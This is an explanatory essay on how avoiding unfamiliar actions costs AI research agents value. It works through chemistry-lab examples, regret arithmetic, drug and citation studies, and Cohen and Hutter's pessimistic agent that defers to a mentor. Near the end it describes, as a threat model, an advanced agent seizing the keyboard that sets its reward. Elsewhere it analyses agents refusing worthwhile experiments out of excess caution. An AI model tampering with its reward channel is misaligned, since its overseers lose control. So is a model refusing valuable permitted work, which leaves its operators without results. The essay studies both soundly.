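# What avoiding the unfamiliar costs AI agents in research and exploration

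## What it means for an agent to avoid the unfamiliar

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, observes the results and chooses again. Agents often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in their data or experience, and some of their errors are permanent. One safeguard is to keep the agent away from such situations. Novelty-averse caution does this by disposing the agent to avoid an action or a state because it is unfamiliar, whether or not anyone knows it to be harmful.

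The safeguard may limit an autopilot or a warehouse robot very little, since most of the work is repeating what worked before. But a research agent that looks for new drugs, materials or reactions is useful mainly in situations that nobody has recorded, so a rule that steers it away from those situations keeps it from most of its useful work.

### A chemistry agent

An agent running a small automated laboratory might have a record of several thousand past reactions and their yields. Each morning, it picks the next experiment. It can repeat a reaction from the record or change the solvent, the temperature, or one of the starting materials.

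The agent's state is its situation when it chooses, including what is on the shelves and what has been recorded so far. Its policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. "Always repeat the reaction with the best yield" is a policy, though a poor one for research. Reward is the number that scores each result, here the yield or the value of a discovery. Repeating the best reaction is exploitation, because the agent uses what it already has, and running a reaction to learn something is exploration.

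Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a stated reference policy. The reference is usually the best possible policy, but *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent with a mentor, a trusted supervisor who starts from the same state. A chemistry agent that never tries anything outside its record has no regret compared with a supervisor who also stays within that record, but it may have enormous regret compared with a chemist who takes risks and gets lucky.

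A catastrophe is an error that no later good performance can make up for. A fire that destroys the laboratory is a catastrophe because it prevents every experiment the agent would have run afterwards, whereas a spoiled batch only delays the work by a day.

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of a large set of reactions a 90% chance of working, about nine in ten will work. Bayesian optimization is a method for choosing experiments. The agent fits a model to past results, uses it to predict each candidate's yield and the uncertainty of that prediction, and picks the next run based on both. Most versions count high uncertainty in a candidate's favor because the result would be informative, whereas a novelty-averse agent counts it against the candidate.

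### Heaven or Hell

A simple example shows why neither attitude can be right in general. Marcus Hutter called it "HeavenHell" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and Plaut and colleagues use it under the name "Heaven or Hell". Suppose the chemistry agent must begin with one of two procedures, A or B, and nobody has tried either. One produces a catalyst that makes every later experiment succeed, for a reward of 1 at each step forever. The other permanently contaminates the laboratory, and every later reward is 0. Everything observed so far fits both a world in which A is the good procedure and a world in which B is.

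Over *m* steps, an agent that knew which world it was in would collect *m*. An agent that does not know, and always picks A, collects *m* in one world and nothing in the other. If it picks A with probability *q*, it expects *qm* in the first world and (1 − *q*)*m* in the second. The highest expected total it can guarantee is therefore *m*/2, by tossing a coin. Its expected regret is then also *m*/2, which grows linearly with *m*. More computing power or a better learning method would not help, because the first action determines how much the agent collects, and the informative observation arrives only afterward.

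The agent may also have a third option, an old reaction that has given a reward of 0.5 at every step. Repeating it seems safe, but the agent then gives up any chance of finding the catalyst. Even the safety depends on assuming that a reaction which has always behaved well will continue to do so. The record is equally consistent with a world in which the thousandth repetition cracks the vessel. With no further assumptions, then, the agent can guarantee neither safety nor success. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe the same limit in terms of design in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. They state that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments, and that telling opportunities from dangers in an unknown environment requires additional modeling assumptions.

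In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to approach the best attainable performance in any environment a computer could simulate. To meet that guarantee, an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, unless the true environment offers near-perfect reward forever, such an agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or become unable to reach the states in which it could be destroyed. For a capable agent, being unable to reach those states is a severe loss of capacity. The definition of success compares the agent with the best policy *from its current position*, so an agent caught in a trap counts as optimal, since nothing else would do better there. Much of reinforcement learning theory, the study of agents that learn from reward, avoids the difficulty by assuming that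 every state can be reached from every other, which makes every mistake recoverable.

A timid agent can also get trapped, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows. The agent in the paper spreads its belief over many world-models, which are hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions. For any fixed policy, such as "use only the solvents in the record", we can add a world-model that matches the agent's ordinary expectations while it follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Suppose this world-model starts with weight 1/2 and the ordinary expectations start with weight ε/2, for some small number ε. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so the added world-model's share of belief stays at 1/(1 + ε). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a departure is then worth at most ε/(1 +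 ε), which is less than ε, so the agent never departs as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε. A chemistry agent that starts with this belief never opens the new bottle, even though that is the only experiment that could correct the belief.

An agent can learn safely about unfamiliar actions only under an added assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in use into three families: all errors are recoverable, the agent has enough prior knowledge to stay safe, or it can get outside help. Work on irreversible errors remains scarce, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) suggests this is probably because a theorist must first explain how an agent could learn about novel actions without trying them.

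### Three dispositions under one name

People call an agent cautious for at least three reasons. It may avoid what is unfamiliar, avoid what it predicts to be harmful, or defer the decision to someone else. The three often go together, but they are easy to distinguish in the chemistry laboratory.

Suppose a supplier delivers ethyl lactate, a mild solvent also used as a food flavoring, and no reaction in the agent's record contains it. A novelty-averse agent would not use it. An agent that avoids predicted harm would, because the solvent has low toxicity and a modest fire risk. The two agents can also differ over a familiar material. Metallurgists have etched steel for generations with nitric acid in ethanol, a mixture that can explode when the acid is too concentrated. If the record holds hundreds of strong batches that happened to cause no trouble, a novelty-averse agent would not object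 to another, but an agent that predicts harm would. A deferring agent would ask a chemist about both materials, so the result would depend on the chemist, who might approve the etching mixture out of habit.

An agent that avoids the unfamiliar may avoid dangers that its designers failed to specify. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) argue that designers could program an agent to avoid all bad outcomes if they could define them, but that in a complex environment they cannot. Their agent instead plans for the worst plausible world-model, and they write that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty". This is a serious argument, and the solvent example does not refute it, because an agent that relies on its own predictions of harm is exposed where it has no data to support them.

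Still, familiarity is only a stand-in for competence, and it can be wrong in both directions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of methods for recognizing unfamiliar inputs, uses the example of a car that reads traffic signs. The designers of a European car didn't plan for Chinese signs. They did plan for rare European signs, but training may have covered them too thinly. The car may also misread a sign that its training data did cover, because the training procedure failed to capture it.

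Some designs measure novelty and competence separately. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a robot controller with a signal for each. When a situation is new but the robot already succeeds, it needs little exploration. When the situation is new and the robot fails, it explores more until the situation becomes familiar, whereas an agent that avoids novelty would explore less. This is sensible for a robot whose mistakes do little harm, but in a laboratory where a mistake could start a fire, the same rule would need to account for how much harm a mistake could do.

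### Unfamiliar by what measure

No experiment repeats exactly, since the room may be a degree warmer or the reagent a week older. An agent that avoided everything literally new would do nothing, so "unfamiliar" has to mean "far from past cases by some measure of similarity". Plaut and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that makes such a measure useful: an action that was right in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two states. Their example is a spot on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based only on the difference in size would be misleading, and a better one would place the two spots far apart.

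Chemistry is full of such jumps. Chemists rely on the principle that similar molecules have similar properties, and they call the exceptions activity cliffs, pairs of near-identical molecules with very different effects. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) reviews studies that found predictive models least accurate at these cliffs. In *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs*, Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues (2026) argue that how similar two molecules are depends on the measure chosen. They took 1,924 compounds that act on a protein of the virus behind COVID-19 and counted the pairs that were at least 90% similar but differed more than tenfold in potency. One standard measure gave 142 such pairs and another gave 7,903, so a list of cliffs for an agent to watch for would change with the measure.

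A similarity measure can also score different things as identical. Chemists' software commonly reduces a molecule to a "fingerprint", a string of ones and zeros that marks which fragments it contains. Blake, Deane and Imrie (2026), in *On the limitations of molecular representations*, computed four common fingerprints for 10.3 billion purchasable molecules. Depending on the fingerprint and its settings, between 2.2% and 40.5% of the molecules had the same fingerprint as a different molecule. Some molecules with identical fingerprints differ 180-fold in potency, after a change as small as the length of a connecting chain. A novelty-averse agent that uses such a fingerprint and has tested one molecule of the pair would treat the other as already tested. Measures learned by neural networks can also be wrong. One gave a similarity of 0.994 to two molecules with very different structures and 0.494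 to two that were almost the same.

How unfamiliar something is depends heavily on the measure used, even when the new thing is a whole chemical element. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) removed every material containing a given element from the training data and then had models predict the energy of forming those materials. For 85% of the elements, the stronger of two models they compared still explained more than 95% of the variation. This was possible because the models described elements by properties such as electronegativity (how strongly an element attracts electrons), which can place a new element among its neighbors in the periodic table. In one database, 76% of the magnesium materials fell within the region that the magnesium-free training data covered well. But when oxygen was removed, 87% of the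 oxygen materials fell outside the well-covered region, and the predictions for those were almost worthless.

Three chemistry agents could have the same record, containing neither magnesium nor oxygen, and still disagree about what is unfamiliar. The first treats the elements as unrelated symbols and refuses every compound that contains either one. The second uses the learned description, accepts most of the magnesium compounds and refuses most of the oxygen compounds. The third compares only crystal structures and may accept both kinds. All three follow the rule "avoid the unfamiliar", but they would run different experiments. The learned description has the best support here, because Li and colleagues found that average error fell as coverage by the training data rose, although the relationship was loose for individual materials.

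Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that having enough data does not remove the need to choose a measure of unfamiliarity. A common method treats a case as unusual when the data around it are sparse, but sparseness depends on the scale. Suppose the agent's past trials cover acidity evenly from pH 1 to pH 7. If the same trials are expressed as concentrations of hydrogen ions, from 0.1 down to 0.0000001 moles per liter, the data are a million times sparser at the strongly acidic end than at the neutral end. An agent that avoids sparse regions would avoid strong acid on the concentration scale and nothing on the pH scale, though both scales carry the same information. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of scale can make any smooth distribution of data perfectly even, or put its points in almost any order of density.

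Ebtekar and Cohen define novelty without using distances. They measure the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest program that could read the agent's history and halt at exactly that moment. "Halt when fluorine first appears" is a short program, so that moment is very novel. Picking out one routine run among thousands takes a longer program, so that run is less novel. This definition works for proving theorems, but the length depends somewhat on the programming language, and a laboratory has no practical way to compute it.

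A more practical approach is to tie the measure to the task. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) describes a detector for robots that responds to changes in how densely obstacles are placed, but not to changes in color or lighting alone. It checks whether the robot performs worse in the new surroundings than its earlier performance guaranteed. The robot therefore has to enter the new surroundings and perform poorly there before the detector can respond. This is acceptable when a collision means a scratch, but too late when a single trial can be catastrophic.

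Even with a good measure of distance from the familiar, someone must decide how strongly that distance should count against an action. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes an agent whose penalty is slightly too high. The agent starts in the mapped part of a small grid, and its goal is in the unmapped part. It repeatedly plans and moves but never enters the unmapped part, even as its programmed drive to explore grows. It comes to no harm but achieves nothing. A research agent's goals are nearly always in unfamiliar territory, where the dangers this caution guards against are sometimes real and sometimes permanent. How much valuable research does the caution prevent, and can an agent get the same protection while giving up less?

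## How much value an agent loses by never trying anything new

How much an agent loses by avoiding the unfamiliar depends on how likely an untried option is to be better, how much better it would be, and how long the agent could use it. A small example with invented numbers shows how these three factors combine.

Suppose the chemistry agent has its laboratory for 100 weeks. The best catalyst in its record yields 1 unit of product a week. The shelf also holds 20 catalysts that nobody has tried. Each has a 10% chance of yielding 5 units a week and otherwise yields nothing, and one week of use reveals which. Assume for now that a failed trial wastes the week but does no other harm.

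An agent that never explores collects 100 units. A second agent tries the new catalysts one after another, keeps the first that works, and returns to the old one if all 20 fail. The *k*-th catalyst is the first to work with probability 0.1 × 0.9^(*k*−1), in which case the agent has wasted *k* − 1 weeks and collects 5(101 − *k*) units in the rest. All 20 fail with probability 0.9^20, about 12%, which leaves 80 weeks with the old catalyst. The 20 ways to succeed add 411.8 units to the expected total, and total failure adds 0.9^20 × 80, or about 9.7. The second agent therefore expects about 422 units. Measured against it, the agent that never explores has a regret of 322 units, about 76% of what it could have expected to collect.

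The search as a whole will probably succeed, even though any one catalyst will probably be disappointing. About 88% of searches end with at least 405 units, and the worst possible result is 80.

### What a trial is worth

With only one untried catalyst, the agent expects 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 99 = 139.1 units from trying it. If it had to commit to the new catalyst for all 100 weeks, it would expect only 50. The trial is worthwhile because the agent can use the result to decide whether to keep using the new catalyst.

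The value of information is how much learning something before a decision raises the expected result. With a free and perfectly reliable report on the new catalyst, the agent could expect 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100 = 140 units, so the report would be worth 40 units. The trial gives the same information but loses an expected 0.9 units of production, so the expected gain is 39.1 units.

More generally, suppose that an untried method works with probability *p*, yields *r* units a week if it does, and could run for *T* weeks, while the old method yields 1 unit a week. Trying the new method gains *r* − 1 units in each of the *T* weeks if it works and loses one unit in total if it doesn't. The trial is worth making when *pT*(*r* − 1) is greater than 1 − *p*. In the example, that is true whenever at least three weeks remain.

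The table changes one number at a time. The searching agent stops trying new catalysts once too little time remains to repay a trial.

| Case | Searching agent expects | Never exploring earns | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 422 | 100 | 76% |
| 1% chance that each catalyst works | 148 | 100 | 32% |
| 0.2% chance that each works | 100 | 100 | none |
| A working catalyst yields 2 units | 174 | 100 | 43% |
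| A working catalyst yields 1.1 units | 100.4 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 10 weeks | 20.9 | 10 | 52% |
| 3 weeks | 3.3 | 3 | 9% |

An agent loses little by avoiding the unfamiliar when its current method is already close to the best possible, or when the job is nearly over. Neither is usually true of a research agent, because its employer wants results much better than existing ones and can use a good result for years.

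The agent doesn't need to know the odds precisely. With 100 weeks ahead, a trial is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 in 401, so an agent that believed the chance was 1% when it was 10% would still search. It matters more whether the untried methods fail together. Suppose all 20 catalysts rely on the same unproven mechanism, so either all of them work or none do. One failure would then rule out the other 19, and the agent's expected total would be 139.1 units instead of 422. An agent that never explores loses 28% of that.

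### When a trial can cause a catastrophe

Now suppose that trying a single new catalyst has a probability *c* of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe ends all the agent's earnings and does damage *L* to everyone else, measured in the same units. The trial is worth making when

(1 − *c*) × 139.1 − *cL* > 100.

At *c* = 0.1%, the agent should run the trial as long as *L* is below about 39,000 units, or 390 times what the old catalyst would earn over the 100 weeks. At 1% the limit falls to about 3,800, and at 10% to about 250. Above 28%, the trial isn't worth running even if nobody else suffers damage.

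If each unit is worth $10,000, the old catalyst earns $1 million over the 100 weeks, and the limit on a loss that has a 0.1% chance of happening is about $390 million. A fire that destroys a $20 million building is well within that limit. If the chance is one in a million, the limit rises to about $390 billion, but a severe pandemic would exceed it. The same expected gain can therefore justify a fairly large risk to the laboratory but not a tiny risk to the public.

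The agent's own loss hardly affects the result. At *c* = 0.1%, the chance of losing all its earnings lowers its expected earnings by 0.14 units. An agent that counted only its own earnings would accept risks of up to 28%, no matter how many people outside the laboratory they endangered. Even when the agent counts *L*, the condition adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. The laboratory's owner gets the better catalyst, while the neighbors bear much of the damage and may never have agreed to the trial.

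Repeated trials increase both the total risk and the expected benefit. If each of the 20 catalysts carries the 0.1% risk, a full search makes about nine trials on average and has a 0.9% chance of ending in catastrophe. The search is still better than never exploring if *L* is below about 36,500 units, which is close to the limit for a single trial.

Novelty affects the condition only through *c*, because an unfamiliar procedure may be more dangerous and the agent's estimate of the danger is less reliable. If the agent estimates the danger at 0.1% when it is really 1%, the acceptable damage looks ten times larger than it is. A tenfold error in the success rate did not change the decision, so a cautious designer has good reason to spend more effort on estimating the danger than on estimating the odds of success, or to have the agent ask a chemist when the answer could change the decision.

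### Returns on novel drugs

The example assumes that untried options usually fail and occasionally produce very large gains. Human research provides some evidence on whether real options follow this pattern, although people choose projects differently from AI agents and face different consequences when they fail.

Drug companies choose between the new and the familiar each time they decide which molecule to develop. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, by Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, scores each drug candidate by how similar its chemical fragments are to those of earlier candidates that had reached human trials. A candidate counts as novel if it differs substantially from even its closest predecessor. Mevacor, the first cholesterol-lowering statin approved in the United States, had a similarity of only 0.25 to its closest predecessor. Zocor, a later statin, scored 0.82 because it closely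 resembles Mevacor.

Krieger and colleagues compared drug candidates of similar age from the same company for the same disease. A candidate that was one standard deviation more novel was 4.4 percentage points less likely to win approval, a relative drop of roughly 24%, since about 18% of all candidates were approved. But the patents on the more novel candidates were worth about 10% more, judging by how the company's share price moved when the patent office granted them. Later patents also cited them 8% to 18% more often. The study counted only patents granted before the drug was approved, so the price change already reflected the chance that the drug would fail. The 10% is therefore an estimate of expected value, as in the catalyst example, and not just the value of a success. It is a much smaller advantage than in that example, and it comes from only 701 candidates, all from publicly traded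 companies.

Krieger and colleagues argue that companies develop so many close copies of existing drugs, even though novel drugs are worth more on average, because they fear running short of cash after a failure. They tested this using Medicare Part D, which Congress passed in 2003 to expand older Americans' coverage for prescription drugs. Companies gained most if their longest-lasting patents covered drugs that older people use. Krieger and colleagues compared these companies with others that sold as much to older people and had as many long-lasting patents, but whose long-lasting patents covered other drugs. The companies with the larger windfall started more novel drug candidates and showed no clear increase in close copies. They also started more novel drugs for children and young adults, so the money probably mattered more than the new demand from older customers.

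This is good evidence that organizations can avoid novelty even when it would benefit them. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, which don't fear bankruptcy unless someone designs them to act as if they did. An agent that loses a large reward whenever a trial fails could avoid novelty in much the same way.

### What failures are worth

In the catalyst example, the agent learns nothing from a failure except to stop using that catalyst. Real failures can be more useful. In the 1970s the Japanese company Sankyo tested compactin, a compound that lowered cholesterol in animals, and dropped it because of adverse effects. The American company Merck then developed a related compound, which became the drug Mevacor.

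Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, tried to measure this effect across the industry. They counted a later candidate as a drug's "successor" if that drug was the earliest one to which its similarity exceeded 0.75. A candidate one standard deviation more novel had 29% more successors, and those successors earned 32% more revenue. Successors of drugs that never won approval earned over $16 billion a year in total, compared with about $10 billion for those of approved drugs. The total was higher because there were far more unapproved drugs, although an unapproved drug's successors were less valuable on average.

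These figures show that similar drugs followed, but not that the later chemists learned from the earlier failure. Some might have found the same molecule anyway. The "unapproved" group also includes drugs that were still in development. Even so, a company that values failed projects at zero, as standard project valuations do, will underestimate what exploration is worth. An agent rewarded only for the yield of its current experiment will do the same.

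Frankel and colleagues also point out that companies take fewer novel drug candidates into human trials and demand more promise from those they do take. The higher earnings of novel drugs that reach the market may therefore reflect this stricter selection rather than novelty itself. An agent that tried novel molecules at random could not expect the same returns.

### Returns on novel papers

Scientific papers show a similar spread of results. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 research papers published in 2001. They called a paper novel if its reference list included a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. One paper that scored highly reported that valproic acid, an old epilepsy drug, blocks an enzyme that helps switch genes off. Of the 861 journal pairs in its references,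 9 were new. The finding led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

About 89% of the papers contained no new pair. Wang and colleagues compared these with "highly novel" papers, the top 1% in each field. Over 15 years, the highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% in their field, but also 15% higher odds of being in the least-cited 10%. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a major success, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance, so it will still almost certainly not become one.

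The rewards of novel work also come late. When Wang and colleagues counted citations over only the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1%. They pulled ahead from the fourth year, mostly through citations from other fields. Journals with high average citation counts were less likely to publish them. A designer who trains a research agent on short-term measures of success could therefore teach it to avoid novel work, even without penalizing novelty.

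These results have two limitations. The sample contains only published papers, so it leaves out projects that produced nothing to publish, and an agent that runs its own experiments also spends resources on projects like those. The measure of novelty may also be unreliable. *New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues) tested this kind of measure on 230,854 physics papers and found that it distinguished novel papers from others poorly. *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* (Shibayama, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven common indicators with scientists' answers about 2,226 of their own papers. Most indicators detected some kind of novelty, but none detected every kind. For a related measure based on rare combinations of journals, a score one standard deviation higher raised the odds that scientists called their paper novel by only 17%. Such a noisy measure may still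 show a real average difference across hundreds of thousands of papers, but it would be a poor guide for an agent choosing its next experiment.

It also matters who the work is new to. In *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026), the researcher Dashun Wang describes a "pivot penalty" for scientists who change fields, based on 26 million papers. Just over 7% of papers by veterans of a field reached the most-cited 5%, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers. The newcomers' papers engaged less with what the field already knew. The valproic acid paper was different because it joined two bodies of knowledge that its authors understood. For an agent, this suggests that an untried experiment in a field it knows well is more promising than an experiment in an unfamiliar field.

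### AI tools and the choice of topics

AI can affect how much scientists explore even when people choose the projects. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that had used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

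To measure the range of topics, they used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. For random batches of papers, they measured the distance from the center of the batch to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The AI papers were also more clustered, and papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other. Of the explanations they tested, the supply of data was the best supported, as scientists used AI most on topics with plenty of data.

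The 4.63% figure comes from comparing papers that used AI with papers that did not. It does not show that science as a whole became narrower, since the AI papers were only 0.75% of the total. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and most of their data predate today's language models. The study is about people using AI as a tool, not about whether language-model agents explore too little when they choose experiments themselves. But it suggests how a system could stay close to the familiar without any rule requiring it to, because people use the system where data are plentiful and it works best.

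*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models how a scientist might respond to such a tool. In the model, research questions lie along a line, and questions close together have similar answers. People are less certain about questions farther from any known answer, and they act only when they are certain enough. The scientist chooses how far beyond the known range to look for the next answer. A nearby answer adds little, while a distant one leaves a gap in which people are too uncertain to act.

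If we measure distance in units of the uncertainty people will tolerate, an answer found at distance *d* is worth *d* − *d*²/6, for distances up to 3. When research costs nothing, the scientist goes to distance 3, where the answer is worth 1.5. If an AI tool perfectly fills gaps up to a certain length but doesn't help with longer ones, a new answer within the tool's range is worth the full *d*, because people can act with confidence on every question in between.

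A tool with a range of 1 changes nothing, since an answer at distance 1 is worth only 1, less than the 1.5 the scientist gets without AI. With a range of 2, the scientist does better by stopping at 2, for a value of 2, and the research becomes less novel. With a range of 4, the scientist goes to 4, farther than without AI. As AI improves, it can therefore first reduce novelty and then increase it. Gans gives the example of a company that would normally raise the dose of a drug by 50% to 70% between tests. If AI can reliably predict the effects of doses 30% to 40% apart, the company takes smaller steps. When research is expensive enough, AI never reduces novelty.

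In Gans's middle case, less novelty is not a loss because people can use more of what the scientist finds. This is a reason not to treat novelty as valuable in itself. But the model assumes that AI can only fill gaps between known answers, so it describes the incentives of a scientist who uses AI this way, not the choices of an agent that runs its own experiments beyond what is known.

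## Planning for the worst plausible case

An agent that maximizes expected reward averages over everything that might be true, so it can accept a small chance of disaster if the average is good enough. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that instead picks the policy that does best under the worst of the world-models it still considers plausible. This rule is precise enough for us to calculate which experiments the agent refuses and what it loses by refusing them.

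### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world-models and gives each one a weight, the probability that the model is true. After every observation it multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. To choose a policy, it ranks the models from heaviest to lightest and keeps the heaviest ones until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest:

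π* = argmax over π of [ min over ν in *M*ᵦ of *V*(π, ν) ]

Here π is a policy, ν is a world-model, and *M*ᵦ is the set of models the agent kept. *V*(π, ν) is the expected value of (1 − γ)(*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …), where the *r*'s are the rewards from now on and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1, so a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5. A higher β adds less likely models to the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

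Suppose the chemistry agent must choose between a new reaction and a familiar one, and has three world-models left.

| World-model | Weight | Value of new reaction | Value of familiar reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new reaction works well | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It gives a poor yield | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| It destroys the laboratory | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

The expected value of switching to the new reaction is 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.818, well above 0.5. At β = 0.85, the first model has enough weight by itself, so the agent considers only the 0.9 and runs the new reaction. At β = 0.95, it has to keep the second model as well, so the worst result is 0.1 and the agent stays with the familiar reaction.

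Neither setting produces sensible caution. Both agents ignore a 2% chance of losing the laboratory, because the third model doesn't enter the set until β reaches 0.98. The more timid agent refuses because of an 8% chance of a poor yield.

The refusal also keeps the agent from learning which model is true. All three models predict the same result for the familiar reaction, so running it multiplies their weights by the same number, and rescaling returns them to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. After a thousand repetitions the agent knows no more about the new reaction than it did at the start, so it refuses again.

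The agent will not even try the new reaction once and go back if the yield is poor. With γ = 0.99, one poor run followed by the familiar reaction forever has a value of 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.496 under the second model, compared with 0.5 for never trying the new reaction. So at β = 0.95 the agent turns down a trial that would lose 0.004 if the second model is correct, but would probably gain 0.4. The trial is valuable because the yield might be good, but the agent evaluates it using a model in which the yield is poor.

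### When the mentor takes over

Since the agent will not explore, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. The agent keeps a second weighted list, of mentor-models, which are guesses about how the mentor acts. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights, and computes *X*, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It compares *X* with *Y*, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and hands the step to the mentor if

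*X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* = 0,

where *Z* is a random positive number. The second condition applies when every policy earns nothing under some plausible model.

In the example at β = 0.95, *Y* is 0.5. Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to be a chemist who always runs the new reaction or one who always repeats the familiar one, and *Z* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. *X* exceeds 0.5 only if the agent draws both the first world-model and the chemist who runs the new reaction, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45. *X* is then 0.9, and *Z* is small enough one time in five, so the agent asks on about 9% of steps.

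If the mentor is adventurous, a single run shows which world-model is true. If the mentor repeats the familiar reaction, the agent concludes that the mentor always will, and its probability of asking again falls to zero. From then on nobody runs the new reaction, although the agent still thinks the reaction has a 90% chance of working well.

### Three guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to, or exceeds, what the mentor would achieve from the agent's current situation. If the mentor always repeats the familiar reaction, a value of 0.5 meets this guarantee.

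They also prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero over time, though the agent may never stop asking completely. If the probability at step *t* were 1/*t*, the agent would ask about 7 times in the first thousand steps and 14 times in the first million.

The main safety result concerns unprecedented events, meaning anything that an action could bring about for the first time. If the agent's world-models can recognize such an event, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never cause it unless the mentor has done so first. Designers don't have to define the event and need only an upper limit on the computation needed to recognize it.

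To see why this works, we can copy the true world-model but set every reward after the event to zero. The two models make the same predictions until the event happens, so no observation before then can lower the copy's weight relative to the original's. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the copy, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor. The kind of world-model that protects the agent here also trapped Leike and Hutter's timid agent.

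The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the copy's weight at the start. If *w* is one in a million, β must exceed 0.99999999 to keep this bound below 1%. Designers can raise *w* by having the mentor act for a long time first, since the true model and its copy gain weight together.

Complicated events usually start with less weight, so the strength of the protection depends on how simple an event is to describe, not how much harm it does. "The first use of ethyl lactate" is simple, but a runaway reaction that requires an unusual mixture of residues, a worn stirrer and a hot night takes longer to describe, so the agent guards against it less. The guarantee also covers good events, so a β high enough to stop the agent from being the first to run a dangerous reaction also stops it from being the first to run an equally simple useful one.

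All of this assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and the mentor's real policy is among its mentor-models. The two performance results also require every reward to exceed some small positive number. For the safety result, the list must include every world-model that a computer can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and a precedent protects people only if the mentor does not break it. Cohen and Hutter do not estimate how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

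### Doing better than the mentor

Cohen writes in a forum post about the Cohen and Hutter paper that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting for itself. Cohen also considers it almost certain, but has not proved, that a more pessimistic agent is less likely to exceed human performance. Cohen writes of an agent pessimistic enough for people to trust, "It is not clear to me how useful the agent would be". The design also needs far too much computing power to run with a realistic list of world-models.

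The agent can still outdo its mentor in some cases by choosing better among things the mentor already does. Suppose the mentor tosses a coin each day to choose between two known procedures, one with a reward of 1 and the other 0.5. The mentor averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that, whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing the better procedure more than half the time.

For more complicated settings they have only an informal argument. They ask how often people fail to notice and use patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed. Their hesitant answer is "very often", so they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to find and use some of those patterns. This is plausible for an agent with a large record, which might notice that yields fall on humid days and schedule its work accordingly. The argument is much weaker for a solvent that nobody has used.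 It also assumes a β of about 0.99, but protection against even a moderately complicated event may need a β so close to 1 that the agent could use only near-certain patterns.

Cohen thinks a much lower β would be enough to prevent one particular disaster. Suppose an advanced agent has one theory that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward-maximizer could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which theory is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both theories expects little reward from this, because under the first theory the operators would be unhappy. Seizing the keyboard is the disaster to be prevented, so the agent is right not to find out. Cohen and Hutter present the case as motivation and do not claim to have settled it.

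### Why a stronger guarantee is hard to get

Matching a mentor is a modest goal for a research agent. According to Cohen and Hutter, the only stronger performance guarantee that theorists have proved for fully general environments is asymptotic optimality. It means that an agent eventually performs near-optimally in every computable environment, but pursuing it can doom the agent, as the first section described.

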